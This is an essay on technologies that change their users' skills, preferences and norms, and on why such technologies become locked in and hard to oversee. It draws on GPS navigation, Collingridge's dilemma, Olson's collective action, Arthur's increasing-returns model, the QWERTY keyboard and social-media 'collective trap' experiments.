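# Useful technologies that change their users: why they become locked in and hard to oversee

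## User-changing technologies and the problem of controlling them

Satellite navigation is an example of a technology that does its job well and also changes the people who use it. A phone or in-car receiver, usually relying on the Global Positioning System (GPS), gives the driver one instruction at a time, which is usually easier than using a paper map. But drivers who follow instructions have little reason to learn the streets, and after years of doing this they may be less able to find their way without the device.

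The size of that loss is disputed. In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled 18 studies and found that GPS use was associated with somewhat poorer knowledge of one's surroundings and a poorer self-rated sense of direction, but had no significant effect on wayfinding (choosing and following a route). In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (2024), Yavuz and colleagues tested 822 people with a navigation game and found no link between reliance on GPS and wayfinding.

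A user-changing technology is one whose use alters the skills, preferences or norms of the people who use it. Many such technologies are harmless, and some are very good. They become hard to control when three conditions hold together: the technology brings real benefits that lead people to adopt it, wide adoption makes it hard to give up, and the changes in its users weaken the judgement they need to notice that something has gone wrong.

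### Skills, preferences and norms

When people say a technology changes its users, they usually mean that it changes their skills. Unaided skill, or how well a person performs a task without the tool, can decline while performance with the tool stays the same or improves. For example, a driver with a working phone may get across town faster than ever but become worse at finding the way without it.

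Preferences can change too. A preference change is a change in what a person wants or values, not in what they believe or can afford. A driver who learns that the ring road is quicker has a new belief, and a driver who can afford the toll road after a pay rise has more money. But a driver who used to enjoy working out a route and now finds it a chore has a new preference, even if the roads, prices and facts are the same.

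Norms are shared expectations about what is normal or proper. When nearly everyone carries a live traffic map, hosts may come to expect guests to give an arrival time to the nearest five minutes and stop accepting "I got lost" as an excuse. These new expectations also apply to guests who don't own a phone.

These changes differ in how easy they are to detect. One can test for a lost skill by taking the device away and timing the journey. A changed preference is harder to detect, because drivers who say they dislike map-reading are sincere, and only a record from earlier years would show that the dislike is new. People who grow up under a changed norm may never learn that there was once a different one, and because a norm belongs to a group, no single person can reverse it through practice or willpower.

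A technology can change its users without harming them. Learning to read changes a person's skills, wants and expectations of others, and few readers would choose to undo those changes.

### Locked in, or just popular?

The exit cost of a technology is whatever a user or a society has to pay for, rebuild or relearn to stop using it. A driver who gives up satellite navigation may need only a road atlas and a few weeks of practice, but the exit cost is enormous for a country that gives up the private car. *Momentum*, an essay on large technical systems, describes how the adoption of the car in the United States led to remote suburbs and the dismantling of public transport. The dense cities that buses and trolleys once served well no longer exist, so Americans who wanted to go back to trams would first have to rebuild their cities around the lines.

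Lock-in is a state in which a technology stays in use because it has become hard to give up, whether or not it is still the best choice. A technology that is hard to give up is not locked in if people would keep it anyway. For example, a town that gave up piped water would need wells, pumps and a great deal of carrying, but its residents would keep piped water even if giving it up were easy.

From the outside, popularity and lock-in look alike: many people use the thing and few people leave. Telling them apart means asking a hypothetical question, namely whether people would keep the technology after free and informed reconsideration. To be informed, they would have to know what the technology is doing to them and what the alternatives offer. To be free, they would have to be able to leave without bearing the exit cost themselves, so that a decision to stay reflected the merits of the technology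 and nothing else. A technology that people would keep on those terms is popular. If they would drop it on those terms, and only the cost of leaving holds them back, it is locked in. (They might be mistaken in wanting to leave, which is why a locked-in technology can still be the best one available.)

Most real cases are probably mixed. Some users would stay and others would leave, and the same person might keep the traffic warnings but drop the turn-by-turn voice. A further difficulty arises when the technology has changed its users. Suppose a survey asks drivers whether they would give up satellite navigation if there were no penalty for doing so. A driver who can no longer read a map will expect to get lost without it. To remove that penalty, the surveyor would have to restore the driver's map-reading skill as well as supply an atlas. If the driver's tastes have also changed, it is unclear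 what restoring them would mean, or whether the driver would have any reason to accept.

### Noticing, judging and correcting

Whether anyone asks such questions and acts on the answers depends on oversight, meaning the ability of users, experts, regulators and voters to notice, judge and correct a technology's harms. Each of these steps has its own requirements.

To notice a technology's harm, someone has to compare how things are with it to some idea of how they would be without it. A driver who never switches the device off does not make that comparison. Researchers can make it for the driver, but they need people who do without the device, or at least can, and such people become scarcer as adoption spreads.

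Judging whether a technology has harmed its users requires a standard for what counts as harm. Suppose heavy users of satellite navigation have a weaker sense of direction. That might be a serious loss, or it might matter about as much as most people no longer knowing how to saddle a horse. Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about the harm because they value the ability differently.

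Correcting a harm caused by a technology takes power and usually an alternative to that technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental, health and safety regulation, divides this power into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. An individual user needs less power, but still needs something to switch to.

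If any step fails, the harm continues. A government may understand a harm but lack the votes to act on it, or have the votes but not know the harm exists.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that societies tend to pass from the second of those predicaments to the first. As Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, its makers and governments can alter it easily, but they do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. Later the consequences are plain, but by then "control has become costly and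 slow". Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the harm from lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. By the time he was writing, these effects were well known but very hard to do much about. According to Croy, a society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, which fails because the predictions are unreliable, or by reacting to the consequences as they appear, which fails because the technology has become hard to change.

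Collingridge attributed the rigidity to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* places more emphasis on the groups with an interest in a technology, which have already formed by the time regulators understand a risk and which resist control. It also argues that, from the start, the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and particular people or firms can collect them, while the harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and fall on everyone.

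In a 1994 essay reprinted in Johnson's *Technology and Society*, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way large systems become harder to change over time. He argued that society mostly shapes a system while it is young, but the system increasingly shapes society as money, skills, careers and institutions build up around it. He offered this as a middle position between the views that technology shapes society and that society shapes technology. He insisted that momentum is "not irresistible", citing American carmakers' move to smaller and cleaner cars after the 1973 oil embargo.

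The dilemma does not hold as a strict law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and concludes that industrial democracies brought many risks under control, though often late. Most of the major successes involved familiar kinds of risk. A new engine, for example, emits known substances that behave in known ways, so regulators need not wait decades to learn their effects. The article credits the success of civil aviation and nuclear power instead to the limited number of technically competent organisations that ran them and built precautions into the equipment and daily routine. Croy also doubts that the only choice is between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He argues that most technologies fall somewhere in between. A forecaster in 1990, for example, could say far more about the electric car than a forecaster in 1908 could say about the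 petrol car.

The control problem is a tendency, and it is stronger in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts risks as hard cases when they depend strongly on how people and societies respond to an innovation. Changes in users' skills, wants and norms are risks of this kind. Nothing like the periodic table exists to help predict them, and they may take years to appear.

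Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. His remedy, which is less well known than his diagnosis, was to prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the arguments around it.

### The judges change too

The dilemma is that people can act early, when they know little about a technology's effects, but can do almost nothing by the time they are well informed. It assumes that they otherwise stay the same, with the same abilities and the same idea of what counts as harm. This is a safe simplification for exhaust fumes. A chemist who has driven to work for thirty years can measure the lead in the air as well as one who walks, and lead is just as poisonous to people who like cars. The simplification fails for a user-changing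 technology, because the technology has already altered the people who judge it later.

Collingridge's two conditions cover noticing a harm and correcting it, but not judging whether an effect is harmful. In his account, the effects are already labeled harmful. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge, and who has the power to act. They note that Collingridge mentions ethics only in passing, although he acknowledged that his inquiry was normative. They also compare his standpoint to that of an engineer looking at a machine tool from the outside, with no part in the development under study. Drivers who rely on satellite navigation do not have that distance from it, and the officials who would regulate it probably do not either.

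Kudina and Verbeek's *Ethics from Within* (2018) examines the dilemma in a case where the standard for judging the technology was itself changing. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, to see how people were putting new meanings of privacy into words. If a device helps change what people mean by privacy, a later judgment about whether it invades privacy will rest on a standard the device helped form.

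When a technology erodes a skill, its harm may become harder to recognize over time. Collingridge assumed that harmful effects become clearer, which is reasonable for pollution, where evidence accumulates. In the early years of satellite navigation, many drivers remember finding their way by map and can say what has changed. After a few decades, most have no such experience to compare with. Knowledge of the harm could therefore rise for a while and then fall, and society might never fully understand it. Having to relearn the skill would also make it harder to give up the technology and correct the harm.

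The late judges have lived with the technology and know its benefits at first hand, whereas people in 1908 could not have known what a car would be worth to a family on a remote farm. Early critics may also object to a technology mainly because it is strange. So a change in the judges does not prove their verdict wrong, but it does make their approval weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect users to be content if the technology is good and also if it has changed what contents them.

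## Why benefits make a harmful technology harder to refuse

To refuse a technology with no benefits, a government needs only good evidence of harm, and even a strong suspicion may be enough. The size of the harm hardly matters, because nobody loses anything by going without the technology.

The same evidence of harm is much less decisive for a mixed technology, one that does both good and harm. Suppose officials value the benefits of a new device at 50, and researchers prove that it also does harm, which they estimate at between 20 and 90. The officials know that the device is harmful, but not whether to refuse it. They would have to narrow the range until all of it lay above or below 50, and their figure for the benefits may be just as uncertain. They would also have to measure benefits and harms in the same units, which is awkward if the benefit is minutes saved on the way to work and the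 harm is a weaker sense of direction.

### A ban and a delay in the same law

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and made both kinds of decision at once. The amendment banned AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban, and the Council, which represents the member states, introduced it in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then, images made by the chatbot Grok had caused a global outcry, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), about nine months after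 the Council introduced it.

The same amendment postponed companies' duties for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and many of these systems are useful. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into other products as safety components.

This is only a loose comparison. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support were not ready. But standards are needed partly because the systems are useful. A government has to say how to make a product safe only if it wants to keep it on the market. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendment weakens the Act and emboldens industry lobbyists, and that lawmakers rushed the bans.

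Even the ban had to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits the sale of systems intended to make such images, but allows the sale of a general-purpose image generator if reasonable safeguards prevent the abuse. It also makes exceptions for virtual try-on apps, anatomical simulations, cartoonish pictures, images to which the person has consented, and doctors treating a patient who cannot consent. Each exception protects something worthwhile, but companies can argue about whether it applies, and regulators have to check.

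Regulators can permit a technology's good uses and prohibit its bad ones when the two are different acts. When a technology changes its users, the same act often brings both the benefit and the harm, so regulators can't permit one and prohibit the other. For example, a driver who follows spoken GPS directions reaches the dentist on time but doesn't learn the streets along the way.

### Early gains and late losses

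*Social Control of Technological Risks* describes early, concentrated benefits and late, diffuse harms, a pattern that biases decisions towards adoption. Officials considering a new navigation device can talk to drivers who got home sooner because of it, but nobody yet knows which drivers will be lost without it in twenty years.

Governments have tried to correct for this by formally assessing new technologies and environmental impacts. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, these assessments have rarely guided decisions in advance the way their designers hoped, and most have shifted to easier questions or become paperwork. Part of the problem is a lack of science to draw on. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* argues that forecasters can make reasonable estimates for climate change but have no comparable basis for estimating the harm that recent inventions such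 as AI or mRNA technology might cause.

Measurable harms also get more attention than other harms. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, notes that effects on things like jobs and profits are easy to express in numbers, dominate media coverage, and suit the analyses that decision-makers rely on. Lost skills are harder to include in these analyses, and changed norms may be left out entirely.

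Uncertainty often makes people less cautious. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can sustain, political pressure favours the optimistic estimates, and overfishing follows despite laws meant to prevent it. The same may happen with a profitable tool whose long-term effects nobody has measured.

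### Why the winners organise

That political pressure comes mostly from one side, for reasons the economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a large group with a common interest will usually not act on it, even if every member is rational and would gain from success.

Suppose ten firms each earn a million pounds from a product, and a million people each lose twenty pounds because of it. The product does twice as much harm as good. Any one of the firms could pay for a half-million-pound campaign to keep it legal and still make a profit. The people who lose money could fund an equally large opposing campaign for fifty pence each. But one person's fifty pence makes no noticeable difference, and people who don't contribute will benefit equally if the campaign succeeds. So each of them leaves it to the others, and the campaign never starts.

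As Olson expected, small groups were well organised in American lobbying. Of 421 trade associations listed in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. Such groups could win a tariff or tax loophole at the expense of millions of people, despite majority rule. He called unorganised groups such as consumers and taxpayers the "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence. Users of a technology that changes them are likely to complain even less than most such groups, because they also enjoy its benefits and may not know they have lost anything.

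This argument has limits. Olson did not think that business as a whole had special power over broad national questions, because it is itself a large group and meets organised opponents there. By his reasoning, the makers of a device should do well when the issue is an obscure technical rule and less well once it becomes a national controversy. Also, when an invention threatens an established industry, the small, well-organised group may be the one that wants to stop it.

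### What refusal costs

Refusing a useful technology also does harm, sometimes more than accepting it would. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares nuclear power with coal. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and the article puts the expected number of early deaths from cancer at about 4,000. Respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A country that turned down nuclear power because of Chernobyl and burned coal instead could easily lose more lives than it saved. (The comparison covers only deaths, and it would look different for a country that chose wind or hydropower instead.)

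People seldom miss a benefit they have never had, so forgoing it does little to stop a government from refusing a new technology. Taking away a technology that people already use is harder, because they know exactly what they are losing.

Some actors do turn down very large benefits. AI Impacts, a research group, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that forgoing geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, gives up one to ten trillion dollars of value a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, also discusses nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. These cases show that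 refusal is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, since the project set out to find refusals.

### Thirty years with a useful tool

Early benefits can lead a society into a position it would not have chosen. For example, suppose a tool brings a gain of 10 a year for five years and then a loss of 3 a year for the next 25. Giving it up after year 5 brings a one-time loss of 80. Nothing is discounted, so a gain or loss in year 30 counts as much as one in year 1.

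| Choice | Calculation | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | none | 0 |
| Adopt and stay | (5 × 10) − (25 × 3) | −25 |
| Adopt and leave after year 5 | (5 × 10) − 80 | −30 |

Adopting the tool was a mistake, because never adopting gives the best total. But once the five good years are over, staying is the better choice. The users keep the 50 they have gained either way, and from then on they will lose 75 if they stay and 80 if they leave. They are locked in, since they would drop the tool at once if leaving involved no loss. An outsider who saw them put up with a loss every year might wrongly conclude that they liked the tool or had miscalculated.

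Waiting until after year 15 to leave is worse, because they lose 3 a year for ten more years and then the same 80, which brings their total to −60.

The result depends on the exit cost. If it were 40, users would do best to adopt the tool, use it for the five good years and then drop it, for a gain of 10. If it were 60, adopting the tool would be a mistake, but users who had adopted it should still leave after year 5. They would do best to stay only if the exit cost were above 75, and adoption would still have been a mistake.

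Anyone who knew all these figures at the start and cared about all thirty years would refuse the tool, so people fall into the trap only if they are ignorant or short-sighted then.

It can be reasonable to adopt the tool without knowing that the later harms will come. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the harms will never appear. The tool would be worth 50 in total without the harms and −25 with them, so adopting and staying has an expected value of 12.5. Because that value is positive, adopting is the better choice given what people know, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

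The short-sightedness doesn't have to be extreme. For a society that adopts the tool and keeps it, the running total first turns negative in year 22. A government that looked twenty years ahead, which is longer than most do, would approve the tool. Even a discount rate of 3 percent a year makes adopting and keeping it slightly better than refusing. And if one generation gets the first five years and another bears the later harms, the early users may foresee those harms and adopt the tool anyway.

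In all these cases, people adopt the tool because of its early benefit. Nobody would adopt a tool that yielded nothing for five years and then caused a loss of 3 a year, however ignorant or short-sighted they were.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes a similar pattern for AI, although its model follows the number of users rather than time. Results may improve while few people use AI, but once enough people do, their quality declines as errors spread and people become worse at judging the output. Each person may still have good reason to keep using AI, partly because others do.

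### Do societies refuse too much?

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation, thought that people were often too quick to resist new technologies. His book *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) covers 600 years of controversy, including attacks on coffee in the Middle East and Europe. In *Why do people resist new technologies?*, a summary of the book for the World Economic Forum, he describes how Ottoman rulers opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have undermined religious leaders. They slowly relented when print seemed to strengthen their own power. Their refusal had more to do with who would gain and lose power than with a careful estimate of harm.

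Benefits can also arrive late and be hard to foresee. When Motorola introduced its mobile phone in the United States in 1983, it cost $4,000, weighed two pounds and took ten hours to charge for half an hour of talk. Nobody assessing it then would have included among its benefits the money-transfer services that Kenyan entrepreneurs later built on mobile phones.

Juma argued that opposition grows when people expect a few to benefit while many bear the risks, and when they expect the risks to come before the benefits. The second condition is the reverse of the thirty-year example. Suppose a tool does 10 units of harm a year for five years, then provides 3 units of benefit a year for 25 years. Its net benefit is 25 units, but a short-sighted society would turn it down. Short-sightedness therefore favours whichever choice is better in the short term, whether adoption or refusal. With satellite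 navigation and other convenient tools that change skills slowly, it favours adoption.

Juma's history is good evidence that societies have refused useful things. It is weaker evidence of how often they do so, because a refusal that prevented a harm leaves less to write about than resistance to a technology that later succeeded.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check whether a refusal rests on status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. It cites a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and 5.8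 percent chose the more reliable option.

The reversal test applies to anything that can increase or decrease. If people think an increase would be bad, one asks whether a decrease would be good. If they say no, they must explain why the present level happens to be the best one, which would be a surprising coincidence. Bostrom and Ord wrote about raising human intelligence, but one could also ask drivers who object to more automation in cars whether they would be better off with less. If they say no, they may just be used to what they have.

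Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the United States may be right not to adopt the metric system, although few doubt it is better, because switching would cost so much. They also accept that a change may be too risky, and they don't think the reversal test favours every change. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles.

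Bostrom and Ord add a second test because people can exaggerate the disruption of switching. Suppose a chemical in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the chemical disappears, so people will become cleverer than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if the extra intelligence is worth keeping, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been worth having without the chemical. The test takes the disruption of switching into account, since people consider it when they decide whether to undo the change.

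These tests are a useful check on people who oppose something because it is new. But status quo bias works against a new tool only before adoption, and afterwards it helps keep the tool in place. The Californian customers with poor service were attached to it, just as the others were attached to good service. Status quo bias also differs from lock-in. The users in the thirty-year example are not biased when they stay, because they really would be worse off if they left.

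### A difference of degree

Very few technologies are purely harmful. Even the European ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, about as clear a case as exists, allows police investigations and the testing of safeguards. Asbestos resisted fire, and leaded petrol made engines run better. So harmful and mixed technologies differ in degree. The greater a technology's benefits, the more evidence it takes to justify refusing it, and the more people will oppose the refusal.

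A technology is hard to refuse because of the benefit it brings over the next best alternative. Suppose that another tool yields 9 a year for the same five years and never does any harm. Refusing the original tool would then mean giving up 5 in total instead of 50. This is one reason chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were easier to give up than you would expect from their usefulness.

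A substitute can also help people who have already adopted a harmful tool. If it cut the cost of leaving from 80 to 60, the users in the thirty-year example should leave after year 5. But a better alternative doesn't guarantee that people will switch, as the American reluctance to go metric shows. When a technology has replaced a skill, the natural substitute may be the skill itself, which people may no longer have.

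## How other people's adoption makes a technology hard to leave

A better alternative often fails because nobody else has switched to it. An American carpenter who went metric alone would have to convert every drawing and timber order, and would benefit little from the simpler arithmetic. If the whole building trade went metric, the same carpenter might welcome the change. So how hard a tool is to leave can depend on what other people do as well as on the tool itself.

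A technology can become more useful to its users as other people adopt it. A fax machine, for example, is useless until someone else has one. Widespread adoption can also harm people who don't use the technology. Either effect can draw people in and keep them there, but only the harm to non-users can leave people who choose sensibly worse off than if the technology did not exist.

### Why everyone ends up with the same technology

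Many technologies have increasing returns to adoption, meaning that they become more attractive to the next adopter as more people use them. This can happen because users need to be compatible with each other or because makers improve the design as they gain experience. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of how such technologies compete. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side happens to gain a large enough lead, the remaining drivers switch to it. Nobody could have predicted which side that would be, because something as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it, and it need not be the better side.

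In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace something outdated. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B immediately and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects that preference, and a part that grows with the number of earlier adopters.

Take someone who prefers B. Let *a* be the payoff from A if nobody else has adopted it, *b* the larger payoff from B on the same terms, and *s* the gain from each earlier adopter. If *m* people have already chosen A and *n* have chosen B, this person will choose A when

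a + s·m > b + s·n

which rearranges to

m − n > (b − a) / s

People who prefer B choose A once A's lead in adopters is greater than their preference for B divided by the value each earlier adopter adds. If the preference is worth 4 and each earlier adopter adds 0.1, the critical lead is 40. When A is 41 ahead, the next person who prefers B takes A anyway. People who prefer A also take it, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same thing happens in reverse if B gets 41 ahead.

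Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers. The walk is certain to reach one of them eventually, and after that it never comes back.

An early accident can greatly affect which technology wins. With a critical lead of 40 on both sides, A and B start with equal chances. If the first ten people happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises to about 62 percent, and a lead of 20 raises it to about 75 percent. Lock-in takes about 1,600 adopters on average, and everyone who follows makes the same choice, even if millions do. The strength of people's preferences also matters. If B's supporters have a preference worth only 2, A needs a lead of 20 to win them over, and it wins about two times in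 three.

Arthur used "chance" to mean events too small for an observer to know about. Anyone who knew the order in which adopters arrived could predict which technology would win.

This model describes only joining, because nobody in it ever leaves. But similar arithmetic applies to leaving if a user's payoff depends on how many people use the technology now. Suppose A has 140 users and B has 60. A user of A who prefers B would gain 4 by switching and lose about 8 because B has fewer users. That user will stay even if switching requires no new equipment or relearning, but would move if everyone else did. Having to buy equipment or relearn a skill would be a further reason to stay.

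Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites are used first. It therefore tends to share the market with other sources of electricity. Arthur also noted that rival technologies can coexist if the gains from further adoption run out.

### Can the worse technology win?

In the basic model, neither technology is better for everyone, so whichever one wins, half of the adopters would have preferred the other. Arthur also considered a case where everyone has the same preferences and one technology is better in the long run. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives numbers for this case in *Path Dependence*. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption. B starts at 4 but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 90 adoptions,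 A is worth 19 to the next person, whereas B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it.

Nobody in this example makes a foolish choice. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the social scientist Scott Page credits W. Brian Arthur with showing that economists could rely on markets to choose the best technology only under certain conditions. The Santa Fe Institute's short account of Arthur's work, *W. Brian Arthur*, mentions Facebook's victory over Myspace as the kind of contest whose winner may owe its position partly to chance.

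The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such outcomes and have reasons to prevent them. Puffert explains that a firm that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. In the example above, the firm would have to make up a difference of 6 for its first customer, 5.7 for the second, and so on until the twentieth, at a total cost of 63. After that, B would attract customers without the subsidy. If the firm waited until A had 90 adopters, the same strategy would cost about 380. A far-sighted owner can therefore rescue the better technology, but needs to act early.

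The rescue also requires someone to own the alternative. Arthur assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology, which is unrealistic for video recorders but true of many alternatives to technologies that change their users. For example, no firm owns the ability to read a map, so no firm will pay people to maintain that skill in the hope of charging for it later.

### The QWERTY keyboard

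The QWERTY keyboard layout became the main test of these ideas. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming, and Remington began commercial production in late 1873. The layout survived even though the mechanism that jammed soon disappeared.

According to Puffert, the Stanford economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that typing schools and manuals happened to teach touch typing first on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought this kept out better layouts, particularly one that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented in 1936. A US Navy experiment during the Second World War had apparently found that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. If so, offices kept using an inferior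 keyboard for decades even though switching would have cost them little.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990 and retold the story in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They had trouble finding the Navy report, but eventually got a copy. In it, 14 typists spent 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent, from 29 words a minute.

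The comparison was badly flawed. The report did not explain how the Navy had chosen the typists, and it gave IQ and dexterity scores only for the Dvorak group. It also calculated the two groups' gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, so the QWERTY starting figure already included some improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis worked out that this alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also cited an expert on office machines who said that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

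Dvorak's keyboard may be better than QWERTY despite the bad evidence offered for it. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the usability expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent, according to Puffert. If the true figure is 5 percent, someone who types for an hour a day would save three minutes a day. If retraining took 83 hours, it would take about four and a half years to make up that time, so most people have good reason not to switch.

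David's account of how QWERTY won has held up better than his evidence that it was much worse than rival layouts. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards had won speed contests, which undermined a popular story that a single contest in 1888 had secured QWERTY's win. But Puffert points out that David's explanation rested mainly on typing schools, which Liebowitz and Margolis did not address. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival layouts, but gave no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming the standard.

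So QWERTY is probably locked in, but only mildly. If everyone could switch to Dvorak's layout without retraining or replacing their keyboards, many would presumably do so for a small gain in speed. Other people's choices matter less than they once did, because anyone can now change a computer's layout in its settings. The main remaining obstacle is having to relearn how to type.

### When is lock-in a mistake?

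Liebowitz and Margolis thought that David and Arthur's supporters were mixing up several claims, which they separated in 1995. All of them involve path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on earlier events and not just on present conditions. They distinguished three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. An island that drives on the left for historical reasons may be just as well off as one that drives on the right.
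- In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome, but they could not have known better at the time, or changing it would cost more than it is worth.
- In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse than one that people could feasibly have recognized and reached. The mistake was avoidable.

Liebowitz and Margolis counted only the third degree of path dependence as a market failure, and said that nobody had demonstrated a real example. This mattered in practice because claims about lock-in soon appeared in antitrust cases, most famously the one against Microsoft (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013, *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*).

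David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that the three degrees are of limited use. Puffert finds the third degree helpful for deciding what a government should do, but thinks second-degree outcomes can still be very costly and worth explaining.

Puffert's best example is Britain's small coal wagons, which stayed in use until the middle of the twentieth century. Research by Scott suggests that replacing them with larger modern wagons, owned and controlled by the railways, would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the railways would have had to compensate the collieries, which owned many of the old wagons, and replacing them would have brought little benefit until most were gone. Both industries came under public ownership after the Second World War, and replacement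 followed quickly. Puffert thinks this may be a third-degree case, although nobody has established whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier.

Many cases involving user-changing technologies fall under the second degree. Early adopters who could not have foreseen the loss of a skill made no avoidable mistake, but their successors may still wish the technology had never caught on, and they may be right.

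### Losses for people who stay out

In the keyboard story, a typist who ignores QWERTY misses out on the benefits of a large network. Other people's adoption can also damage what non-users already have. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who control pests by encouraging insects that eat them. If the neighbours spray, pesticide drifts across and kills the useful insects, so a farmer who would rather not spray may have to start.

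Other people's adoption of a product can create a collective trap, in which people choose to use a product they would prefer did not exist. The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for such a trap in social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). They suggest that a student who isn't on a platform misses more jokes, invitations and news as other students join, and eventually joins to avoid missing out. Early users usually join because they like the platform, but later ones may join only because staying out has become unpleasant.

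Economists normally measure how much people value a product by asking how much they would have to be paid to give it up. This assumes that everyone else keeps using it. For a student on TikTok, the comparison is between using the app and being the only person on campus who doesn't. It doesn't capture the preference of someone in a collective trap, who wants nobody on campus to use it.

The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students both questions, with real money at stake. The students said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those who had said they would accept it. Students therefore had reason to answer honestly, because overstating their price might lose them a deal they wanted, and understating it might oblige them to deactivate for too little.

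The group version required everyone taking part at a university to quit together. In the working paper *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers explain that they truthfully promised to carry this out if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for users of each platform:

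| Four weeks off the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting while everyone else stays | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Quitting when the other participants also get offers to quit | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participants quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

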